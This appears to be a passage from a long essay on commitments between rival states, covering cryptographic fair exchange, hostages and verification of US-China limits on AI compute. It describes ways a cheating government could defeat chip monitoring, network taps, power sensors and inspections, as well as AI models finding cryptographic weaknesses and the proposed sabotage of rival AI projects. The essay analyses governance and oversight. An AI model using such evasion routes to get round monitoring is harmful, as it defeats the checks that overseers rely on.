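The two sides can release their secrets gradually, one bit at a time, with a proof that each bit is genuine. A side that quits is at most one bit ahead, and both sides can search for the remaining bits by trial and error. If the quitter has 40 bits left to find and can test a billion combinations a second, it needs about 18 minutes. A victim with an equally fast computer needs about 37 minutes to find its 41 bits. The method needs no outsider, but it assumes that the two sides have similar computing power. If the victim's computer were a thousand times slower, its search would take 25 days.

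Another method needs a third party only if one side cheats or crashes, which is why Asokan, Shoup and Waidner call their version "optimistic". Each side first sends the other its signature, encrypted so that only the third party can decrypt it, with a proof that the right signature is inside. If one side then fails to send its unencrypted signature, the other can have the third party decrypt the copy it already holds.

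This brings back a referee, which has to be honest and available but doesn't have to punish anyone. A small state could in principle do the job for two superpowers, but both would have to trust it, and Khrushchev's remark that there were no neutral men suggests how hard that could be. A fair exchange of signatures also doesn't make either side do what it agreed to.

Alice and Bob can make quitting expensive by locking up deposits on a public ledger, a record that many computers maintain together, such as the one behind Bitcoin. Whoever fails to open their commitments by a deadline forfeits their deposit to the other. If the car is worth $10,000, quitting after a lost toss gives Alice a half chance of winning it, which is worth $5,000, so any deposit above $5,000 deters her.

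The people who run the ledger's computers then act as the referee, because they have to record each message before the deadline and carry out the payment. A divorced couple can't easily coerce thousands of operators, but a dominant state might threaten them or cut their connections. The deposit might also be trivial compared with what the state could gain. The ledger can register only digital events. It can pay out automatically when an opened commitment fails to match its hash, but someone would have to report whether a missile had been destroyed.

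### Proofs and joint calculations

The bubble test for warheads is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof. In both the physical and digital versions, the verifier learns only that the statement is true, and the prover has almost no chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

An early example is the full version of the coin toss in Blum's paper, where Bob multiplies two secret primes to make a 160-digit number that both sides use in place of the simple one-way function. Bob could rig the toss if this number had the wrong form, but if he revealed its factors to prove its form was right, Alice could cheat.

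The proof uses arithmetic with remainders after division by Bob's number. If the number is sound, every square has roots of two kinds, which we can call plus and minus; otherwise, each square has roots of only one kind. Bob sends Alice 80 squares, and she asks at random for a plus root or a minus root of each. With an unsound number, Bob could meet each request only half the time, so his chance of meeting all 80 would be less than one in 10²⁴. Alice learns nothing about the factors, because she could produce similar answers herself by choosing roots of the requested kinds and squaring them.

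Combined with commitments, such proofs can cover sealed data. In principle, a government could prove that its sealed list contains at most 700 missiles without opening any entry. The same holds for any statement that a computer could check if it had the secret data.

Secure two-party computation lets two parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. For example, two governments could each enter the size of their arsenal and learn only whether both are within a limit of 1,550 warheads. Cryptographers call such a protocol secure if a cheating party can do no more harm than it could if an incorruptible third party collected the inputs privately, did the calculation and returned the results. The protocol therefore replaces a neutral verifier for the calculation itself.

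With only two parties, the usual guarantee is weaker. According to Moran and colleagues, a cheating party may see its own result first and then decide whether the other side gets one. The results can also reveal more than the two sides intended. If A could repeatedly ask whether B's arsenal was larger than a number of A's choosing, A could find any figure below 2,048 in 11 questions. The two sides could prevent this by sealing their inputs before the first calculation and proving that every later calculation uses the same inputs.

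### What these methods cannot prove

Even the imaginary third party doesn't know whether the inputs are true. The definition Moran and colleagues use allows a cheating party to submit any value. A government with 1,900 warheads could enter 1,500, and the calculation would correctly report that 1,500 is within the limit.

Sealed lists, like the warhead tests, can't reveal undeclared weapons, because every proof about a list stays valid when the government leaves missiles off it. Cameras and sensors that sign their readings can reduce this problem, but each side has to trust that nobody has tampered with the equipment or placed it where it records nothing. Proofs about how a company trained an AI model likewise can't rule out a second, undeclared training run.

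A proof about existing data cannot show what a party will do later. A sealed promise not to build a weapon proves only that someone wrote it. The exceptions are actions a computer can carry out by itself, such as releasing a key or transferring a deposit, and even these depend on someone keeping the computer running.

Cryptography can still make retaliation easier to coordinate. If an inspector finds a missile that is missing from a signed list, the host can't claim to have declared it. Both sides have the same record, which reduces the problem of private monitoring. But the host could call the missile a dummy, and the injured side would still have to decide how to respond.

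### The attack on HAWK

All of these methods, except the simplest coin tosses between people in one room, depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In 2026, AI systems began to find weaknesses in some of them.

HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much faster attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

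HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The model found a symmetry in the lattice that lets an attacker work in about half as many dimensions (Straznickas and Weis, 2026). For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected amount of computation needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported a running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. If running time is proportional to the amount of computation, the earlier attack would have taken about 28,000 years on the same machine.

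Larger versions remained impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would have restored the intended security but made HAWK too inefficient to compete, so its designers withdrew it. Leo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that several earlier attacks had come very close. A human reached similar results later the same week. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI can break schemes that human experts could not, but stronger evidence that two years of public review offer less reassurance than they used to, since any large government can afford $100,000.

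### The December disclosure

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the flaws were in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for quantum-resistant cryptography. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods.

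Three days earlier, the NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, had called the discoveries part of "a significant threat" and urged operators of national security systems to move faster to the new standards. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised readers to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key cryptography (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

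Bitcoin's signatures use elliptic curves, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out, but the companies did not say whether the flaws affect those curves. If they do, an attacker might be able to forge a signature and take a deposit meant to guarantee good behaviour.

Hash functions are probably safer. One of the new standards relies on them alone, and the companies consider those standards unaffected. Anthropic's July report described better attacks on two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon, but each improvement was less than a factor of ten. A gain of that size makes no practical difference against a seal that would take 2¹²⁸ attempts to break.

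### Seals that must last for years

A sealed weapons list might need to stay secret for decades, whereas a sealed coin toss needs to stay secret for a few seconds. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data, hoping to read it later. A rival could store a sealed list in the same way, and the host could not take it back.

The other property of a commitment, that its author can't change the content, is easier to preserve. It matters only until the author reveals the content. If the two sides learn in time that a scheme is weakening, the author can make a new commitment under a stronger scheme and prove that the content is the same.

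For a long treaty, it therefore makes sense to choose a commitment whose secrecy doesn't depend on an unsolved problem. Blum's coin toss used one. The square Alice sends gives Bob no information about which kind of root she chose, however powerful his computer is. Only the guarantee that she can't switch roots depends on the difficulty of factoring. Blum did not expect the factors of Bob's number to stay hidden for more than five years, so he set a five-year limit on disputes. No commitment can provide both secrecy and a guarantee against switching when the opponent has unlimited computing power.

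The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks AI codebreaking has arrived at a good time, because the world is already replacing its older algorithms. The main exception he sees is that AI might undermine all the hard problems on which cryptography relies. He also mentions a less extreme case, in which AI breaks public-key cryptography but not one-way functions. Commitments, Blum's coin toss and zero-knowledge proofs would still work then. Secure two-party computation and the nearly fair coin toss probably would not, because the known methods need stronger assumptions than the existence of one-way functions.

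Secret knowledge of a weakness is especially dangerous between rivals. The two companies reported their findings to the US government, and China might now reasonably doubt any scheme the US proposed. The US and China could require signatures under two unrelated schemes, so that a forger would have to break both. If each scheme had an independent 10 percent chance of being secretly broken, there would be a 1 percent chance that both were broken. But an AI system that is good at breaking one scheme may also be good at breaking the other, so the real figure could be higher.

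Monitoring equipment has the same problem. The NSA notes that algorithms built into devices can be difficult or impossible to update, and a sensor at a missile base might stay there for the life of a treaty. The two sides would need to agree in advance how to replace a failing algorithm, and a side that had secretly learned to break the old one would have a reason to delay.

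## Hostages, mutual vulnerability and small steps

Inspections and cryptographic proofs help each side find out what the other has done. Two rivals can also reduce what each would gain by cheating, either by each leaving something it values within the other's reach or by dividing the deal into small steps.

### What a hostage has to be worth

A hostage is something valuable that one party places within the other's reach and loses if it breaks the deal. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) thought game theorists should study this ancient technique. He compared it to two gangs meeting in a place so public that neither could escape after massacring the other.

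Suppose each side in the running example gives a hostage that is worth K to it and loses it by defecting.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − K |
| **A defects** | 5 − K, 0 | 1 − K, 1 − K |

Losing the hostage has the same effect as a referee's fine. Cooperating is the better choice for each side once K exceeds T − R, which is 2 here. Raub (2009) derives the same condition in *Commitments by Hostage Posting* for a game in which only one side can cheat. If K is between 1 and 2, each side still cheats on a cooperator but cooperates with a defector, so the game becomes Chicken.

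Hostages enforce cooperation even in a known last round, when a threat to end cooperation deters nobody. But both sides have to give one. If only A does, B still defects and A gets a payoff of 0. The handover is therefore a fair exchange problem, in which neither side wants to go first. If the hostages are people, the two sides can exchange them simultaneously, for example by having two delegations cross a bridge at the same time.

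A hostage can also offset the risk of breakout. With δ = 0.9, a lag of one round and a 60 percent chance that a breakout succeeds, cheating is worth 35.6 and keeping the deal is worth 30. The hostage then deters cheating only if losing it would lower the violator's payoff by more than 5.6 in present value. If a successful breakout also puts the hostage out of the holder's reach, this threshold rises to 14, because the violator loses the hostage only 40 percent of the time.

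### What the holder might do

Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* retells the Norse myth of the Fenris wolf. The gods want to bind the wolf and promise to free him if he can't break the fetter. No higher power can enforce this promise, so the wolf demands a guarantee, and the god Tyr puts a hand in the wolf's mouth. The gods leave the wolf bound, and Tyr loses the hand. The hostage didn't secure the promise because the gods valued a captive wolf more than Tyr's hand.

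In another respect the hand was a good choice, because the wolf had no use for it. If the gods had deposited gold, the wolf could have gained by keeping it whatever they did. Suppose A deposits something with B that is worth 3 to each of them. B can keep it and claim that A cheated. If this ends cooperation permanently, B loses 2δ/(1 − δ), so B gains by keeping the deposit whenever its δ is below 0.6. A court or a bank would normally prevent this, but two dominant agents have neither.

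The hostage should be precious to the giver and worth little to the holder. In Oliver Williamson's example, a besieged king should hand over a princess he loves but his enemy has no wish to keep. Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) distinguishes such safeguards, which support exchange, from threats that one side makes to seize an advantage.

A hostage of this kind doesn't compensate the holder for a breach, and the holder gains nothing by destroying it afterwards, so the giver may doubt that the holder would. The holder may also misjudge how much the giver values it. Schelling points out that a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to prove that he doesn't dislike her.

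Giving a hostage can still be informative. Raub's example is an employee who buys a house near a new job. The purchase makes leaving more expensive and suggests that the employee doesn't expect a better offer elsewhere. Similarly, a government that planned to cheat would be less willing to give a hostage, because it would expect to lose it.

### Whole populations as hostages

Schelling imagined sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia, with each new class arriving before the last one left. He doubted that the United States would ever start a nuclear war against Russia while the children were there. Two governments could get the same effect without moving anyone, by leaving their populations undefended. The ABM Treaty later came close to this by limiting missile defences.

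The arrangement is stable only if neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Each side should therefore protect its missiles and leave its cities exposed. Schelling supposed that a government needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack and that each attacking missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying one.

| Missiles the victim starts with | Missiles needed to leave only 100 |
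|---|---|
| 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 800 |
| 800 | 2,400 |

A treaty that allows each side 800 missiles may be safer than one that allows 200, because a cheat would need a much larger secret force to gain an advantage.

Tan gives a formula for how large a prize would justify a first strike. If the strike disarms the victim with probability π, and otherwise provokes retaliation that inflicts a loss of D on the attacker, the prize must exceed D(1 − π)/π, ignoring the cost of the strike itself. With D at 100, that threshold is 900 if π is 10 percent, but only about 11 if π is 90 percent.

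Critics object on moral grounds that this form of deterrence threatens people who have no say in what their government does, including children. Defenders reply that the threat is meant to ensure it never has to be carried out. But it deters only if the other side believes someone would carry it out, even though retaliating after an attack would save no one.

Mutual vulnerability also has practical problems. A false alarm could start a war that kills the hostages on both sides, and an undefended country is exposed to an accidental launch or an attack by a third state. The threat is also far too large for most violations. No American government could credibly have threatened nuclear war over the radar near Krasnoyarsk, for example. The Reagan administration hoped to escape the arrangement altogether. According to the Reagan Library, it said in a 1985 statement that it was investigating technologies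 that might one day make the country less dependent on offensive nuclear weapons.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Tan argues that nuclear deterrence has no counterpart in a race to AGI, because the loser could not strike back. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threatened state would avoid this problem by acting before its rival wins. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM in 2025.

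*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) recounts the argument that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project that seemed to endanger their survival, which would in effect make each side's most advanced AI project a hostage. The sabotage could range from covertly degrading a training run to physically damaging a data centre.

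If the threat works, it lowers q, the chance that a breakout succeeds. Suppose a bid for dominance would succeed 80 percent of the time without interference. If the rival has a 70 percent chance of noticing the bid in time, and its sabotage then works 70 percent of the time, the bid succeeds about 41 percent of the time, which is below the 50 percent limit in the running example, so patient sides could keep a deal. If both of the rival's chances were 50 percent, the bid would succeed 60 percent of the time, and no amount of patience would be enough to keep the deal.

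The first premise of the MAIM proposal is that each side can see the other's bid for AI dominance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal suggests. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford objects that AI development has no red line as clear as a nuclear attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* finds that the proposal does not yet meet standard conditions for deterrence, such as a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat.

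These objections are serious because the sabotage would be preventive, as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) note in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Unlike a state retaliating after a nuclear attack, which knows what has happened, a state that sabotages an AI project has to guess what the project would have become. If bids are rare, most of the projects flagged by even a fairly accurate test will be ordinary ones.

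The original proposal included greater transparency into data centres, which would make bids easier to see but might also show a saboteur where to strike. Schelling's work suggests a different remedy. When danger builds through many steps, a small penalty for each step is more credible than a large one at some critical point. States could respond to minor advances with minor interference, though each response would still be an attack on the other side's property.

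Sabotage may also not work. *Against racing to AGI* warns that cyberattacks might not do enough damage to stop a project, and that improving hardware and algorithms would probably make any deterrence temporary. A determined state could also try again. If each attempt had a 20 percent chance of escaping both detection and sabotage, four attempts would give it a 59 percent chance of at least one success.

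The last premise is that the conflict stays limited. *Against racing to AGI* cites the danger that someone in the chain of command "doesn't get the word", as can happen in a nuclear crisis. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds the danger of preventive war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed reducing these risks by agreeing in advance on levels of escalation and building data centres far from cities.

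Hendrycks and Khoja reply more broadly to the critics that states would be inclined to sabotage threatening projects anyway, and that stabilizing measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM would create the danger. *Against racing to AGI* also accepts that a race without deterrence would raise the risk of escalation, and that deterrence could buy time for safety research. But a state willing to attempt sabotage might still fail to notice a bid in time or to stop it.

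### Dividing the deal

Schelling describes two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money. If they pay in small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment, and a party that cheats early loses the rest of the deal.

In the running example, suppose two sides divide a single round into 100 equal steps, each with payoffs one-hundredth as large. A side that cheats on a step gains 0.02 and loses about 0.02 for every step that remains. The last step is the only one where cheating forfeits no later gains. If the steps follow quickly and parting on bad terms would leave each side worse off by a little more than 0.02, perhaps through lost trade, neither has a reason to cheat at any point. If the deal were carried out all at once, that loss would have to be more than 2.

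Small steps also help when neither side knows what kind of partner it has. In Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment*, two partners jointly choose the stakes of their relationship, and each decides whether to cooperate or betray. In the best equilibria, the stakes generally start low and grow, and partners who intend to betray reveal themselves quickly. Two well-intentioned partners can succeed however pessimistic they are about each other at first. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) found that a strict test of whether partners would renegotiate also selects a plan that starts small.

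The stakes can't rise too fast, though, or a cheat will wait for a bigger round. Suppose a cheat's discount factor δ is 1/4 and, compared with no deal, it gains 2 by cooperating and 4 by cheating. If the stakes more than double from one round to the next, it does better to cooperate now and cheat in the next round. Going from 1 percent of the full stakes to 100 percent would therefore take at least seven increases.

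Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, tested the idea of small steps with a prisoner's dilemma played twice, in which players chose how to divide the stakes between the rounds. Players learned to put the smaller stakes first, which improved their results. The experiment supports the basic mechanism, but laboratory players risk far less than governments.

### Going first without an agreement

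The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side should begin alone, in a strategy he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, gives ten rules for it. A government should announce small conciliatory steps in advance, carry them out on schedule and invite the other side to respond in a form of its own choosing. The steps should be easy to verify and spread over different areas. If the other side reciprocates, the steps can grow. If it doesn't, the government should continue with steps of about the same size for a considerable time.

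Under GRIT, unlike tit-for-tat, a side continues to make concessions after the other defects. This suits a stag hunt, where the other side holds back out of mistrust. But in a prisoner's dilemma, the other side can accept each concession and give nothing in return.

Osgood's main example is what he calls the Kennedy Experiment. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere unless another country resumed. Five days later Khrushchev welcomed the move and said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Further exchanges followed until November. According to the Belfer Center, Kennedy knew Osgood's earlier book on the strategy. Osgood counts the experiment as a success because the two sides answered most of each other's steps in rough proportion. But the test ban signed that summer also followed years of negotiation,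 so the gestures were not its only cause.

### The Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. Time reported that in December he offered to admit American inspectors to resolve questions about cheating if the United States joined the halt. He extended the halt several times, once after the United States had tested again. The United States carried out 15 underground tests between the start of the halt and August 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban*.

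The US government called the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests propaganda and said the Soviets had sped up testing beforehand. It also noted that they had broken an earlier moratorium with about 40 explosions in a few weeks. It offered instead to let Soviet experts measure an American test in Nevada. FBIS (1986), the US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, judged that Gorbachev's August extension was aimed mainly at Western critics of Reagan. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

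Gorbachev followed Osgood's advice to persist, but he asked for one specific and substantial concession that the United States did not want to make. American officials said they needed tests to keep existing weapons reliable and to develop new ones, and the Strategic Defense Initiative also depended on testing. A State Department spokesman said a moratorium was "not in our security interests", according to the Los Angeles Times. If he meant it, Washington preferred mutual testing to a mutual halt, so the two sides were not in a prisoner's dilemma and greater trust would not have been enough. The moratorium is weak evidence against small steps in general, but it shows that a unilateral concession can't create a common interest.

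### When a single step is decisive

Small steps protect each side only if no single step matters too much. Suppose cheating on step 60 of the 100-step deal would probably give the violator permanent dominance. An outside stake slightly above 0.02 could still deter cheating on the first 59 steps, but would be far too small to deter it on the sixtieth.

Good conduct through the first 59 steps would prove little. An impatient cheat would probably have revealed itself early, but a patient rival that wanted dominance would have good reason to keep its first 59 promises. Splitting step 60 into smaller steps would help only if the danger could also be split. Two states can remove missiles a few at a time, but if one secret training run could decide an AI race, it would make no difference how small the earlier steps had been.

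The two sides could stop at step 59. Osgood's first rule similarly barred any initiative that would reduce a state's capacity for unacceptable nuclear retaliation. A nuclear power can follow that rule by keeping enough protected missiles. If Tan is right that the loser of an AGI race could not strike back, a state would have to stop before its rival came within reach of winning, and it might not know when that point had come.

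## Could the United States and China check limits on AI?

The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI, so they have no limits to verify yet. But Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and their governments began a dialogue about AI's risks. Researchers have worked out how the two countries could check a stricter agreement.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May produced, at most, an intention to talk about AI. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, the leaders discussed AI only lightly, and neither side's official summary mentioned their competition over technology. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) was more hopeful, writing that the meeting helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

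The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, where Beijing writes "AI".

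Neither statement defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

A government has some reason to hide an incident, because reporting it may be embarrassing or reveal a weakness in its systems. Suppose a report harms the sender by 1 unit and benefits the recipient by 3, and a side caught hiding an incident loses the reporting channel for good. If each side has one incident a year and δ is 0.9 a year, the future value of the channel is 18, so a 6 percent chance of being caught is enough to make reporting worthwhile. If each side has an incident only once in ten years,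 the future value falls to 1.8 and the chance needed rises to 56 percent. The channel is therefore easier to sustain for frequent minor incidents than for rare disasters, unless a disaster would also hurt the side that hides it.

The November meeting took place in Shenzhen on the 19th. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The day after the meeting, he announced a further understanding, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

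Bessent gave a narrower version in the same interview, saying that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. This version might not cover a drone choosing a single target, which the broad version would. The Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, mentions no military agreement. In it, Xi says only that the two countries should cooperate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

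*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Neither has announced a way to verify it. Verification would be very hard because a drone that waits for a human's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the approval step overnight.

The understanding may hold anyway, because leaders have their own reasons not to let a machine start a war. If so, the situation is closer to a coordination problem than to a prisoner's dilemma, and compliance would be little evidence that the two governments could keep a promise that required them to give up more. The temptation to break the understanding would grow during a war if the side that waited for human approval was losing.

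### Finding the chips

A limit on AI development has to apply to something inspectors can count. Most proposals use compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, because large models need thousands of specialized chips that few companies can make. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), each side has to check that the other side's declared computing follows the rules and that the other side has no undeclared computing large enough to matter.

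Inspectors could start by visiting data centres and counting the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that they compare the count with the host's declaration and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. This needs no new technology and could begin immediately, but the host would have to let foreign inspectors into some of its most valuable buildings.

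Chips could also report their location. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. A slow reply is inconclusive, since the network may be busy. The method fails if the host extracts the key, because the host can then put the key in a small device near the server and move the chip anywhere.

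The chip's designer would have to build in this function, so both governments would have to trust the designer. If the Chinese government bought American chips, it might suspect a hidden function for spying or for shutting down its data centres. Washington would have the same worry about reports from Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for any method that relies on the chips themselves.

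### Checking what the chips did

After counting the chips, inspectors need to know what the host used them for. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, which resembles a financial audit:

1. The data centre keeps a log of every job its chips run, and could seal each entry with a cryptographic commitment so that nobody can rewrite it later.
2. Inspectors choose some entries at random.
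3. A separate cluster of chips that both sides trust runs parts of those jobs again and checks that the results match.
4. The inspectors add up the chip-hours they can account for and check that too few remain for a forbidden training run.

Repeating a computing job exactly is hard because chips round off numbers as they calculate, and small differences in the order of operations can change the result. Inspectors therefore need to control these differences or know how much results can vary without cheating.

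Two kinds of device could check the log independently. A network tap copies the data that passes between chips, and a secure processor compares it with the declared job. A power meter or other analog sensor measures how heavily the chips are being used, which can reveal that a supposedly idle machine is running. Power readings alone don't reliably identify the job, because a determined government could disguise one kind of work as another.

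Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical without looking at any code. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, each group of 128 chips has fast internal connections but only a slow link to the outside. Suppose the link carries one megabyte, or more than 100,000 words of text, each second. The chips could then serve an ordinary chatbot. But to train a model with 100 billion parameters across many groups, each group might have to send 200 gigabytes after every step. That would take 2.3 days per step, or 63 years for 10,000 steps.

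That figure depends on the training method. If engineers found a way to exchange a thousand times less data, the same transfers would take 23 days. Scher and Thiergart list progress in this kind of distributed training as one of the core difficulties for verification.

The remaining methods rely on people. Employees could report violations through a protected channel, inspectors could interview staff, and intelligence agencies could keep spying. If 500 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 92 percent. If only 20 people know, the chance is 10 percent.

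Tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet germ-weapons programme and kept it largely hidden, so a large workforce does not guarantee that someone will reveal a secret project. Employees of a closed state project do not decide independently whether to speak, since the same fear or loyalty can keep all of them quiet. A project that uses AI systems to do much of its research might also need fewer people.

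### How much of this is ready?

Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers and argue that each, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | Who would build or run it | How a cheat might defeat it | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chip designers | Extract the keys or exploit a hidden flaw | Some features are common; insecure chips may need replacing |
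| Network taps | Makers whom both sides have vetted | Tamper with the tap or disguise the data | Still need development; some versions could be added to existing chips |
| Power sensors and re-run jobs | Both sides, with a trusted cluster | Submit code and data designed to pass the check | Need research, sensors and trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Governments or a joint office | Use few, loyal staff | Ready now, but of uncertain effectiveness |
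| Staff interviews | Inspectors | Coach staff to lie | Simple and well precedented |
| National intelligence | Each government alone | Conceal the project | Already possible without the other side's consent |

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of a secure processor for monitoring chips in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips, but they expected most of the technical methods to need years of research. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that governments could probably evade the chip-based and device-based layers until there was substantial progress. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), however, Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology.

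Physical access can often replace a missing device, as Scher and Thiergart emphasize. If no tap is ready, inspectors can live beside a data centre, as the Americans lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk. But the Americans stayed outside the factory, while inspectors would have to go into the data centre. Better devices would therefore let a host reveal less, as well as making cheating easier to catch.

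How much six layers help depends on whether they fail independently. If they did, and each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, together they would have a 98 percent chance. But if a host able to defeat one technical layer could defeat all three, and staff loyal enough to keep quiet could defeat the other three, the six layers would be no more effective than two, and the chance of detection would fall to 75 percent.

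More layers also mean more false alarms. If each layer wrongly flagged an honest host 5 percent of the time, at least one of the six would do so 26 percent of the time. The two governments would need to agree in advance how many layers had to raise an alarm before either could respond.

### A computer both sides trust

The cluster that re-runs jobs is the hardest part to build, because it has to protect the host's secrets and give the inspector accurate results. The cluster would itself be a neutral verifier. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

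The cluster could be in the host country, so that the host's models never leave it, with guards from both sides controlling the building. It would have no outside connection and would report only whether a job matched its log entry. Either side could have tampered with the chips, so the two would need to take apart a random sample and use the rest, as with warhead detectors.

The cluster would need only about 1,000 chips to repeat 1 percent of the work of 100,000 chips of the same speed. These could all be guarded in one building, but there would be far too many to examine one by one.

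A leak would do great harm. A warhead inspection might reveal parts of a design, but a copied AI model is the finished product. Suppose that a side loses 100 units of value if its best model leaks, and that each year of inspections carries a 2 percent chance of a leak. Its expected loss from being inspected is then 2 units a year. By the earlier condition for mutual access, a side with a discount factor of 0.9 will keep its data centres open only if seeing the rival's is worth at least about 2.2 units a year.

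Some monitoring devices could also enforce the agreement. A secure processor that can monitor a chip might also be able to shut the chip down, so each side would risk losing the use of its data centres if it broke the agreement. But whoever controlled the shutdown command could disable a rival's computing in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, but if the United States and China were the only parties, the violator could veto its own punishment.

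Governments could also use trusted hardware to test each other's models without copying them. Some chips already have a protected mode that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's data hidden from the other. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. They add that the tests are immature, so two governments might agree on a model's score and still not know whether the model was safe.

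### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organization that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, published a draft treaty in 2025. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI until it could proceed safely. People could keep using existing systems.

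The draft sets its limits in total arithmetic operations. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. Developers would have to report runs above 10²² in advance. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and place it under monitoring.

If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a cluster of 16 would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, and a cluster of a thousand would take about a month. The low threshold for clusters therefore leaves a wide safety margin, but it would subject many universities and ordinary businesses to inspection. By comparison, the six layers of Baker and colleagues are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

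The draft also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Its drafters accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The Shenzhen meeting suggests they are right, since Trump arrived opposed to much weaker rules.

### A hidden data centre

A government could cheat by leaving some chips out of its declaration. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. The supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, whereas a government can divide a project among many small sites.

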